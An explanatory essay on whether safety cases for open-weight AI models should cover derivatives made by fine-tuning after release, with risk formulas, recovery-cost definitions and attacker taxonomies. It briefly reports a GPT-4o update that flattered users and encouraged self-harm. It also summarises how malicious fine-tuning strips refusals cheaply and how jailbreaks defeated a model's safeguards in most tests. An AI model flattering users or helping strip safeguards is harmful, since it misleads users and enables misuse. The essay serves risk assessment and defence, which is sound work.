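# Should safety cases for open-weight AI models cover fine-tuning by others after release?

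## Open weights, fine-tuning and safety cases

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside a neural network, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets their values, which determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without anything further from the company that trained it.

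A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use or release. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft for decades, and AI developers began to adopt them around 2024. For an open-weight model, it is unclear whether the safety case should cover only the released checkpoint (the exact version the developer publishes) or also derivatives (the models other people make by changing that checkpoint). Downstream modifiers, the people and organisations outside the developer that make derivatives, all start from the same download, and they range from a hospital adapting a model to its own records to someone who wants help with an attack.

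### What publication hands over

People often call these models open source, but most frontier releases leave out the training data and pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard open-source definition. This omission makes it harder to reproduce a model but matters much less to someone modifying one, because further training starts from the weights.

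In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions to its model Kimi K3 three days after unveiling it, because demand had exceeded the company's computing capacity. Moonshot planned to publish the weights later that month, which would let other organisations host and modify the model, as Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Moonshot could refuse new users while it was the only host, but after publication each host decides for itself whether to accept them.

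Most of the controls that closed developers rely on operate where users access the model. A closed developer runs the model on its own servers, and users reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The developer can filter prompts and answers, watch accounts for signs of misuse, check who its customers are and ban those who break the rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) rates content filters as very effective against accidents and misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks. A developer can also ship a filter with open weights, but according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), anyone running the model can trivially switch it off. The developer also cannot see these users' prompts to monitor them for misuse,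 and they have no accounts it could ban.

Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after release. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that taking down the download page still slows the spread. But existing copies stay in use, and a corrected version helps only if the people running the old one choose to install it.

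Some protections are included in the downloaded model because the developer built them into the weights. Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests without removing the underlying knowledge. Data filtering leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Both protections depend on weights that anyone who modifies the model can change.

The leading open-weight models are close to the best models available. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier, and that the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October.

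### How fine-tuning works

Training a large model from scratch begins with random weights. In the long first phase, pretraining, the network processes trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), and its weights are adjusted to better predict the next token. Casper and colleagues collect evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in this phase. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data or tasks. Because it starts from the finished weights, whoever modifies the model keeps the benefits of the developer's pretraining and pays only for the additional training.

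In full fine-tuning, every weight may move, which for a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the common cheaper method. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In the notation of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), lightly simplified, a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns becomes

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a number the user picks to set the strength of the change. The saving comes from r, the rank, which is tiny compared with d and k. A square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A and B together have 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the inventors of the method reported in *LoRA* (2021) that it cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor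 of 10,000 and the memory requirement by a factor of three. Across the four models they tried, quality matched or beat that of full fine-tuning. Adding BA to W₀ gives an ordinary matrix of the original size, so the derivative runs as fast as the model it came from.

Training methods also differ in what the modifier has to supply. Supervised fine-tuning needs prompts paired with the answers the trainer wants. Reinforcement learning instead needs a program or a person to score the model's own attempts, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use both methods to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The main technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that human raters like, as Bengio and colleagues explain. Developers also train the model to refuse requests at this stage, so a modifier can remove refusals with the same kind of training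 that added them.

Derivatives of open-weight models are common. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It selected a varied handful for closer study, including coding models, safety classifiers and models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals.

### Safety cases and where they come from

AI researchers usually borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. Its Defence Standard 00-56, which the UK AI Security Institute reproduces in *Safety cases at AISI*, requires a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular application and environment. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*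 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Sectors such as energy and transport had traditionally relied on design rules to assure safety. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise.

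*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's illustration, a system fails if its yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people is one in ten million or more. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, including who can access the model and how. The illustration assumes a hosted model that anyone with a free account can use, with a second AI system that flags suspected violations to staff.

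The argument is structured as a tree. A top claim splits into sub-claims, which split again until each is narrow enough for a test or an expert judgement to support it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this structure to cyberattacks. Its top claim is that deploying the system does not create unacceptable cyber risk. The developer breaks that risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and concentrates on the easiest ones, since a system that fails at those will very probably fail at harder ones. The developer then tests the system on security exercises that stand in for each scenario. The evidence consists of the test results and reasons to believe that the testers got the system to perform as well as it could.

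AI developers' interest in safety cases dates from 2024, when the UK institute made them a research programme. Anthropic included "affirmative cases" in its early plans for more dangerous models, and Google DeepMind listed a safety case, checked by a team simulating attackers, among its deployment safeguards. The safety frameworks that these companies publish are policies for all of their frontier models, while a safety case concerns one system and has to justify the framework's thresholds as well as show that the developer kept to them.

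Safety engineers have reservations about AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues complain that most of them argue from tests at deployment, whereas in other industries the safety case begins with design and continues until the operator takes the system out of service. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made over many years, and test flights are one step among many. The complaint applies especially to open-weight models, because a developer can make careful decisions before release but can't take the model out of service afterward.

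### Inability arguments and safeguard arguments

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the available arguments into four categories, using the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), in jail (control) or law-abiding (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for its safety (deference). Work on misuse has mostly used inability and control arguments. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) builds its misuse safety cases from these two.

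An inability argument holds that the model can't do the harm in any realistic setting. Its standard form has several steps:

- A red team, meaning people paid to think like attackers, lists the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe if it carried no restrictions at all, for instance if the developer had published it.
- The team designs safe stand-in tasks that anyone following those routes would have to manage.
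- The developer shows that the model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning aimed at them, and that such fine-tuning reliably brings out what a model can do.
- The model must go on failing as people modify it during the period the safety case covers.

Supervised fine-tuning suits the third step better than reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward but does little to make a model try behaviour it has never shown. Failing to draw out an ability with reinforcement learning is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks it than failing with supervised fine-tuning.

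A safeguard argument accepts that the model could cause the harm but claims that protective measures prevent it. This is broadly what Clymer and colleagues called control, although later work on misuse also counts refusal training as a safeguard. Developers need safeguard arguments as models improve. In *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, the UK AI Security Institute warns that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test scores approach the danger threshold.

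The fullest worked example is Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which deals expressly with models behind an API. Their hypothetical developer uses refusal training, identity checks, input and output classifiers, account bans, cash rewards for reported weaknesses and daily patches. A red team measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past all this. The developer then estimates risk as

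R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts to cause the harm, D the damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time people are willing to invest. The risk the model adds is R with the model deployed minus R without it. Safeguards lower R by wasting the attacker's time. If r requests to an unprotected model take a time r/Q, where Q is the number of requests made per unit of time, the same r requests to the protected model take r/Q + E(r), and E(r) is the time lost to evading safeguards.

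### A refusing model and its altered copy

Suppose a developer publishes a model that refuses, in every test, to help with a certain kind of attack. Someone with the right skills could fine-tune the refusals away and upload the altered model, and people without those skills could then download it and ask the same questions. Thousands of such copies already exist. Tse and colleagues treat this sharing as a central feature of open release, because only one capable team has to remove a model's refusals for ordinary users to get an altered copy.

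In the safeguard argument, E(r), the time lost to safeguards over r requests, now falls to roughly the time it takes to find and download the altered copy, however many requests the third person makes. The chance of success rises to what it would have been with no safeguards, apart from the cost of running a large model, which is still considerable for the biggest ones. The developer's measurements of the released checkpoint remain accurate, but they don't apply to the altered copy that the attacker uses.

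The planned response also fails once the weights are public. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a method for defeating every safeguard became public. A developer that reacts within one month is therefore in time, because it can restrict access if nothing else works. But a developer can't restrict access to weights it has already released. Their safety case also depends on the safeguards staying in place, and they cite as evidence that nobody outside the developer is likely to have both the motive and the means to remove them. That is reasonable for a hosted model, but publishing the weights gives outsiders the means.

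Testing the altered copy also checks the inability argument. If the developer tested only the version that refuses, the low scores may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge, and the altered copy's scores will show which. A developer that follows the 2024 recipe avoids this mistake, because it assumes the model has no restrictions and tests it after fine-tuning.

The harder requirement is that the model must stay incapable for as long as the case applies. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring capabilities after deployment, or withdraw a model if better tools built around it make it dangerous, but they note that both remedies require secure weights. If the weights aren't secure, the developer has to forecast, and to show a wide margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. The margin in Buhl and colleagues' illustration allows for a year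 of improvements in prompting and supporting software, plus additional training that uses over 10% of the computing power spent on pretraining. Once progress has used up the margin, the developer must write a new safety case. That case can lead the developer to withdraw a hosted model, but if the weights have been published it can only inform the next release, so the margin has to be wide enough at publication.

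## The case for judging what a model can become, and the objections

A safety case argues for a single top claim, and the developer of an open-weight model has at least three to choose from. The claim can be about the model as published, what others could make of it within a given attack budget, or what the release adds to existing models. The attack budget is the compute, money, data, skill and time that the developer assumes someone modifying the model has.

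| Top claim | What the developer asserts | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint claim | The released checkpoint, run as published, is safe | Tests of its abilities and refusals, including attempts to get round the refusals with clever prompts |
| Derivative claim | Every derivative that someone could make within a stated attack budget is safe | Malicious fine-tuning by a team with at least that budget, and reasons to think that others could not do much better |
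| Marginal claim | Release adds little to what people can already do | The same worst-case tests on the new model and on the best existing ones, and a comparison of how easy each is to obtain and use |

Malicious fine-tuning is fine-tuning meant to remove a model's refusals or raise its ability to do harm. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, where they describe training OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

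The claims are easier to compare in symbols. Let M be the released checkpoint, and let D(M, b) be the set of models that someone can make from it with budget b, including M itself. Let h(x) be the help that a model x gives to someone attempting a particular kind of harm, and T the most help that the developer will accept. Then:

- Checkpoint claim: h(M) ≤ T
- Derivative claim: h(x) ≤ T for every x in D(M, b)
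- Marginal claim: max h over D(M, b) − max h over D(E, b) ≤ ε

Here E stands for the models people already have, and ε is a small allowance. When the budget b is zero, D(M, b) contains only M, so the checkpoint claim is the zero-budget case of the derivative claim. The marginal claim does not depend on T, so it can be true of a model with dangerous derivatives if equally dangerous models already exist. It can also be false when all of a model's derivatives stay below T, if everything else available is much weaker.

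Evidence for the checkpoint claim is the easiest to collect but covers the least. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and found it possibly more robust to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI also noted that anyone who hosts the model can still circumvent its safeguards.

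The derivative claim is harder to support because a red team can only report the worst model it managed to make. Tse and colleagues point out that tests that only prompt the model and read its answers give a lower bound on what someone could extract from the weights, and they want auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states. Fine-tuning raises that lower bound, but another team may still know a better method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

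The AI company Thinking Machines Lab relied mainly on the marginal claim for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that neither model was at the frontier, so the company mostly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make a harmful ability easier to use, which a comparison of test scores alone would miss.

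### The argument for going beyond the checkpoint

The case for a wider claim has four premises:

1. A developer that decides to publish a model answers for the foreseeable results of that decision.
2. Other people will foreseeably modify the model, and they can do it cheaply.
3. After publication the developer can neither prevent the modification nor undo it.
4. A derivative can do harm that the checkpoint does not.

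If these hold, a safety case that stops at the checkpoint leaves out some of the results the developer is responsible for. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that everything the developer does before a release matters more because the release is irreversible. The argument doesn't settle whether the developer should make the derivative claim or the marginal claim, and it doesn't imply that the weights should stay private.

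### Whether the modifier alone is responsible

Someone who removes a model's refusals and then uses it in an attack has made a free choice. On a common view in ethics, the attacker is therefore to blame and whoever supplied the model is not. The law is partly consistent with this view. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists product liability for those who deploy modified models among the remedies for stripped safeguards.

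However, an attacker who misuses a hosted model also makes a free choice. Safety cases for hosted models, including the worked example by Clymer and colleagues, largely estimate what malicious users will attempt and how often they will succeed. If a user's guilt cleared the developer of responsibility, no developer would need a safety case against misuse. Two parties can be responsible for the same harm, and the main purpose of a safety case is to estimate how much harm to expect.

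Leaving responsibility to whoever modifies the model also does little to prevent the harm. Gomes, who defends open weights, concedes that liability gives commercial actors an incentive to behave but does not address non-commercial misuse. His remedies for stripped safeguards also include safety tests before release, which are the original developer's job.

Developers often invite modification by releasing models under permissive licences, so they can hardly treat it as an intrusion. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that these licences grant such broad rights to modify and redistribute a model that they leave little legal room for restricting its use.

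The objection is partly right. A modifier who contributes a large private dataset, months of expert work and a great deal of computing power has done much of the work of making a dangerous model, so the developer is less responsible for it. If the modifier only had to remove refusals from a model that already had the dangerous knowledge, nearly all of the ability came from the developer. The recovery cost, which is the smallest attack budget that brings a model to a stated level of dangerous capability, measures this difference. In effect, the derivative claim is that the recovery cost is higher than b.

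### Whether anyone can assess endless derivatives

Developers can foresee that people will modify their models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of "abliterated" versions of gpt-oss, copies with the safeguards deliberately removed, appeared after its release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to models, estimates that removing safety training takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing.

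It is much harder to foresee what people will make from a particular model. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, and users increasingly upload derivatives. Most derivatives of a model don't exist when its developer writes the safety case. The developer will never hear of many of them, or of the tools people connect to them, and nobody could test them all.

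A developer doesn't need to. To show that no derivative exceeds T, it is enough to put a limit on the worst one, and a red team can search for the worst one directly because it knows what an attacker would want. An engineer who designs a bridge for the heaviest permitted load does not need a list of the lorries that will cross it. Tse and colleagues take this approach when they ask developers to reason about a distribution of possible variants. They want the worst-case analysis to include every way of changing a model, such as:

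- pruning, which deletes some of the weights
- quantization, which stores the weights less precisely
- merging, which combines the weights of several models
- distillation, which trains another model on the first one's outputs
- steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs

The comparison with a bridge is too generous in one respect, because an engineer can calculate the load, while a red team may overlook the best attack. Derivatives also build on one another. Suppose one group spends heavily on a specialised model and publishes it, and a second group then removes the model's refusals for a few hundred dollars. The second group's model contains the work of both, though that group spent little. The budget in the derivative claim therefore has to cover the whole chain of modifications, including those that people share for free.

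### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Gomes's main objection is that closed models have the same weakness. He cites experiments by Qi and colleagues, who compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, through the company's own fine-tuning service. The attack needed only ten examples and cost less than $0.20. Qi and colleagues showed the same weakness in Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta. Gomes argues that the vulnerability exists wherever developers offer fine-tuning, as they do for most commercial models, and that restricting the distribution of weights closes one route without fixing the underlying problem.

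Companies that sell fine-tuning of closed models need the same scrutiny as developers who release open weights. Their safety cases should cover the models customers can make, because a case limited to the base model would have the same gap as one for an open release. This is a reason to widen safety cases for closed models, but it doesn't justify narrower ones for open models.

Closed developers can also do more about a bad derivative, because the customer's model stays on their servers. They can inspect the training data, test the model before the customer uses it, filter its answers and delete it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that the provider of a fine-tuning service can detect a fine-tuning attack and revoke access, while a developer that has published the weights can do neither. Detection will sometimes fail, particularly when an attack needs only ten examples,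 but a provider that discovers the attack later can still withdraw the derivative.

Thinking Machines Lab includes monitored API access and hosted fine-tuning among the options for releasing a model in stages. It would widen access only when the evidence supports doing so. During hosted fine-tuning, the developer can see what people turn a model into and can still stop them.

Some writers accept that release is irreversible but doubt that this calls for action in advance. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants that anyone can download a model and retrain it to hack, but he would still wait. He estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which gives some time to prepare, and he expects governments to react strongly after the first serious incident. He thinks hacking might do billions of dollars of damage before then,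 but that society would survive it.

Alexander argues against campaigns for a ban, so a developer could accept his view and still test what its model can become. His argument also depends on harm arriving gradually. He acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a large attack might come without a smaller one first as a warning. Even a quick ban would leave downloaded copies in use. Mcmurchie (2026) adds in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that biological capabilities released today could be just as deadly in 2035, no matter how much safer newer models are by then.

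### How much a derivative adds

The gap in risk between a checkpoint and its derivatives depends on how reliably the checkpoint refuses harmful requests. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to reject malicious tasks, and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques and no retraining. An attacker hardly needs a derivative of that model, and a claim that the checkpoint itself is safe fails even if nobody fine-tunes it. The gap is widest for a model that has dangerous capabilities but refuses reliably, so a developer with excellent refusal results has particular reason to test derivatives.

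Nathan Lambert objects that weights alone do not give people a dangerous capability. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written in April 2026 after Anthropic announced a model with exceptional hacking ability, he points out that a leading model also needs specialised software and a great deal of hardware. He guesses that serving a model with 8 trillion parameters would take on the order of 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, so far fewer people could afford to run it than could download it.

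This is a good reason to include running costs in the attack budget, but a weaker reason to ignore derivatives, because an organised criminal group could pay $10,000 a day and one host can serve many users. Running costs also fall while the weights stay available. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

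Lambert was also reassured that open models took 6 to 18 months to reproduce a capability after it appeared in a closed lab. The delay was shorter for cybersecurity. Fasano and colleagues judged in September, five months after the announcement, that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but CAISI's separate assessment also put GLM-5.3 ahead of other open-weight models in cyber capability. Lambert had already conceded that cyber abuse might make releases above some level of capability "morally grey".

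### Whether worst-case reasoning would forbid open release

Someone can always imagine a worse modified version of a model, so a developer that reasons from the worst case might never publish anything, which would be a considerable loss. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged the US government not to restrict open weights.

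They and others see several benefits in open models. Independent researchers can examine a model and revise its makers' choices, and companies and private users depend less on a few suppliers. The Stimson Center, a security think tank, warns in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that gated releases and export controls may concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while the weaknesses that expose computer systems to attack go unrepaired. Gomes stresses the position of poorer countries. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the graphics processors used for AI, so many governments can adapt a downloaded model but couldn't train their own. Hedlin argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that the United States should develop safer open models of its own, because otherwise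 China will control the ecosystem.

An unlimited worst case would indeed rule out every model, because a modifier with an unlimited budget could ignore the download and train a dangerous model from scratch. D(M, b) would then contain dangerous models whatever M was, so the derivative claim needs a stated budget. Within a budget, some models pass and others fail. Before publishing their models' weights, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both fine-tuned the models to see how harmful they could become.

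Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a similar position in a statement from July 2026. He opposes banning open weights as a category and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He would require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and he welcomes proposals to exempt weaker ones, such as those from startups and universities. He disputes the companies' view that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years even in the best case.

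Gomes also argues that restriction displaces risk. If people cannot get open models through legitimate channels, he expects them to turn to foreign providers and unsupervised tools, where nobody can audit what they do. His evidence is indirect and includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both concern restrictions by governments or employers. A single developer that holds back one model leaves every existing open model available, so there is less reason to expect the same displacement.

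His alternative is to build controls into AI chips, beginning with a signed record of every training run above a certain size. But that record would not include the removal of a model's safeguards, which by his own account takes a negligible amount of computing.

People still disagree about what to do when a capable model fails. *Beyond the Binary* (CFG, 2026) proposes tiers of openness and concludes that a developer must not release a model at all if it cannot do so safely. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz believes that nothing can make frontier open-weight models safe, but he accepts that people can reasonably disagree about whether to publish one anyway. He also suggests keeping some of the research benefit by giving outside researchers access to a model's internals without putting the weights online.

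Mowshowitz's view would allow a developer to publish a model whose derivatives it could not show to be safe, on the grounds that the benefits were worth the risk. That may sometimes be the right decision, but it means accepting a higher T, and the developer should state this openly in the safety case. Benefits to competition or research do not make a derivative less dangerous. A developer can count benefits to defenders as evidence of lower risk if it can show that defenders will patch their systems before attackers exploit them.

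### Four hard cases

Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes an open-weight model on clinical records and infectious disease research. The resulting model gives doctors better advice, as intended, but it is also better at answering questions about dangerous pathogens and less likely to refuse them. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that both benign and malicious fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released. CFG warns that standard tests often miss the change. The claim about the released checkpoint is still true, but it doesn't apply to the hospital's model.

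The derivative claim may not cover the hospital's model either. A developer that set the budget for a lone attacker will have assumed less data and expertise than a hospital group has. If the hospital publishes its model, the lone attacker can download it. The budget therefore has to reflect the most capable groups likely to share their work, whatever their intentions. The hospital also has some responsibility, since it could test for hazardous skills before publishing. Under the marginal claim, the developer would ask how dangerous an existing model would become if fine-tuned on the same records. If it would be about as dangerous, the new release adds little risk.

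A safety case is much easier to make for a small model far behind the frontier. Such a model may satisfy the checkpoint and derivative claims even if it never refuses a request, because it lacks the ability to do serious harm and would not gain it from a modest amount of training. A short round of tests should be enough. But a model can be behind the frontier and still be dangerous. If the best closed models crossed T a year ago, a model seven months behind them has crossed it too.

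Some derivatives would require a state's resources, such as secret data, a large team of specialists and computing power comparable to the original training run. These requirements exceed any budget that fits criminals or small groups. If the developer also considers states, the derivative claim may fail for nearly every capable model, so it does little to help the developer decide whether to publish this one. The marginal claim is more useful here, because a state with such resources can often build its own model. Amodei suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and never publishes.

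However, states differ greatly in their AI resources. Gomes notes that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing-cluster performance and China about 15%. For a government that could afford to fine-tune a leading model but not to train one, published weights might save years of work, and the marginal claim would have to account for that.

Thieves can also turn a closed model into an open one. Someone who steals the weights can modify them as freely as someone who downloads them. Let p be the chance that the weights get out during the period the safety case covers. The risk from a closed model is then roughly

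(1 − p) × (risk while hosted) + p × (risk once others have the weights)

For an open release, p, the probability that others get the weights, equals 1. A closed developer with a 5% chance of losing its weights should count a twentieth of the risk from derivatives, so it too needs to estimate what others could make of its model. A thief might limit the damage by keeping the weights private, but leaks can spread. Mowshowitz gives the example of Llama 1, whose weights got out after Meta gave download links to a limited group. Unlike publication, theft is someone else's crime and not the developer's choice, but the developer can foresee it and reduce p by spending more on security.

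## Which attackers and what budget to assume

To make a derivative claim, a developer has to choose an attack budget. To do that, it needs to define what the budget covers and describe the people who might have it.

### Worst-case capability and recovery cost

Let θ stand for the released weights, and let an attack a be any procedure that turns them into a derivative, a(θ). As before, h is the help that a model gives to someone attempting a particular harm, which developers estimate from scores on dangerous-capability tests. The worst-case capability at budget B is the highest score that any affordable attack can reach:

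H(B) = max h(a(θ)) over all attacks a with cost(a) ≤ B

The recovery cost K is then the smallest budget at which the worst case reaches the threshold T:

K = min {B : H(B) ≥ T}

The derivative claim holds if K is greater than B. H(B) never falls as B rises, because an attacker with more resources can do everything that one with less can. The shape of H also matters, because two models might both stay below T at $10,000, while one crosses it at $11,000 and the other only at $10 million. Readers can see that difference if the developer reports results at several budgets.

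The hard part of the definition is the maximum. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) distinguishes a guarantee against one specified attack from a robust guarantee, which must hold for every attack in a stated family. A red team's best result is only a lower bound on H(B), so the recovery cost it measures is an upper bound. If a team reaches T for $5,000, the cost is at most $5,000, but failing to reach T after spending $5,000 does not show that the cost is higher.

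Studies are hard to compare for the same reason. *TamperBench* (2026) points out that researchers choose different attacks, assume different attackers and measure success differently. It runs nine attacks on 21 open-weight models under common rules. The worst result from nine attacks is a better estimate of H(B) than the result of a single attack.

### Compute, data, skill and time

An attacker needs enough of every part of the budget, but the parts can partly replace one another. An attacker with money can buy computing time or hire an engineer, and one with enough time can learn the skills instead. Several combinations of compute, data, skill and time may therefore be just enough to reach T, in which case no single figure would describe the budget needed for recovery.

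An attacker is limited by whichever resource runs out first, and having more of the others doesn't help. Hardly anything limits an attacker who only wants to remove refusals, since that takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars at most. An attacker who wants to teach a model knowledge that its developer filtered out needs material containing that knowledge, and probably also the expertise to tell whether the model's answers are right.

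Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the need for training data would limit an attacker. This matters a great deal because the need for compute offers little protection. They estimate that an attack of thousands of training steps, each of which is one update to the weights, may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Researchers often state the attacker's budget as a number of steps.

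The number of fine-tuning steps is a poor measure of how much compute an attack needs. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks from several studies. One attack with 2,000 steps of low-rank adaptation took 0.38 hours on an A100 chip, while the paper's own reinforcement learning attacks took 1.33 to 1.83 hours on a newer H200 for only 100 steps. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tested models pretrained on filtered data, argues that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the compute, code and expertise to run more. A safeguard that survives 100 steps but fails at 1,000 therefore adds very little to the effort of recovering the harmful capability.

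The attack method also changes which part of the budget limits the attacker. With reinforcement learning, Feng and colleagues needed no harmful answers, only the questions and a second model to score the replies. These attacks also damaged the models' general abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did. A developer that relies on harmful answers being scarce should therefore test reinforcement learning as well.

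The attacker also uses part of the budget to run the finished derivative. The UK AI Security Institute found that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when they can generate more tokens, and that earlier tests had underestimated attackers by keeping token budgets small. A developer that does extensive malicious fine-tuning but stops each test early will underestimate H(B).

### Who the attacker is

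James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes a standard way to describe attackers by rating them on six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

| Attribute | What it covers | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Ability to run, extend or modify AI models | Writes prompts for existing services | Makes breakthroughs that others thought impossible |
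| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field, apart from anything AI supplies | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | Structure of the group | One person or a handful | Institution with 100 or more members |
| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already available | Consumer devices and public resources | Large permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Money for further purchases | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
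| Time horizon | Duration of the effort, including preparation | Under a day | Over six months |

The attributes vary independently, so "moderately capable" can describe very different attackers. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone and has less than $1,000, several months and access to a university laboratory. Another is a criminal group of five that has up to $1 million and wants a payoff within a week. The group has better AI skills than the researcher but knows less about its targets. Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps the researcher with planning, since the researcher already has the relevant knowledge, and whether it fills gaps in the criminals' knowledge.

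Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve frontier developers as of April 2026 and found that most left the attacker vague or implicit. The company Magic gave the most specific description, a talented computer science undergraduate spending three months and $1 million on compute. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe an attacker. Most of the developers with detailed descriptions make closed models, while major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no such descriptions.

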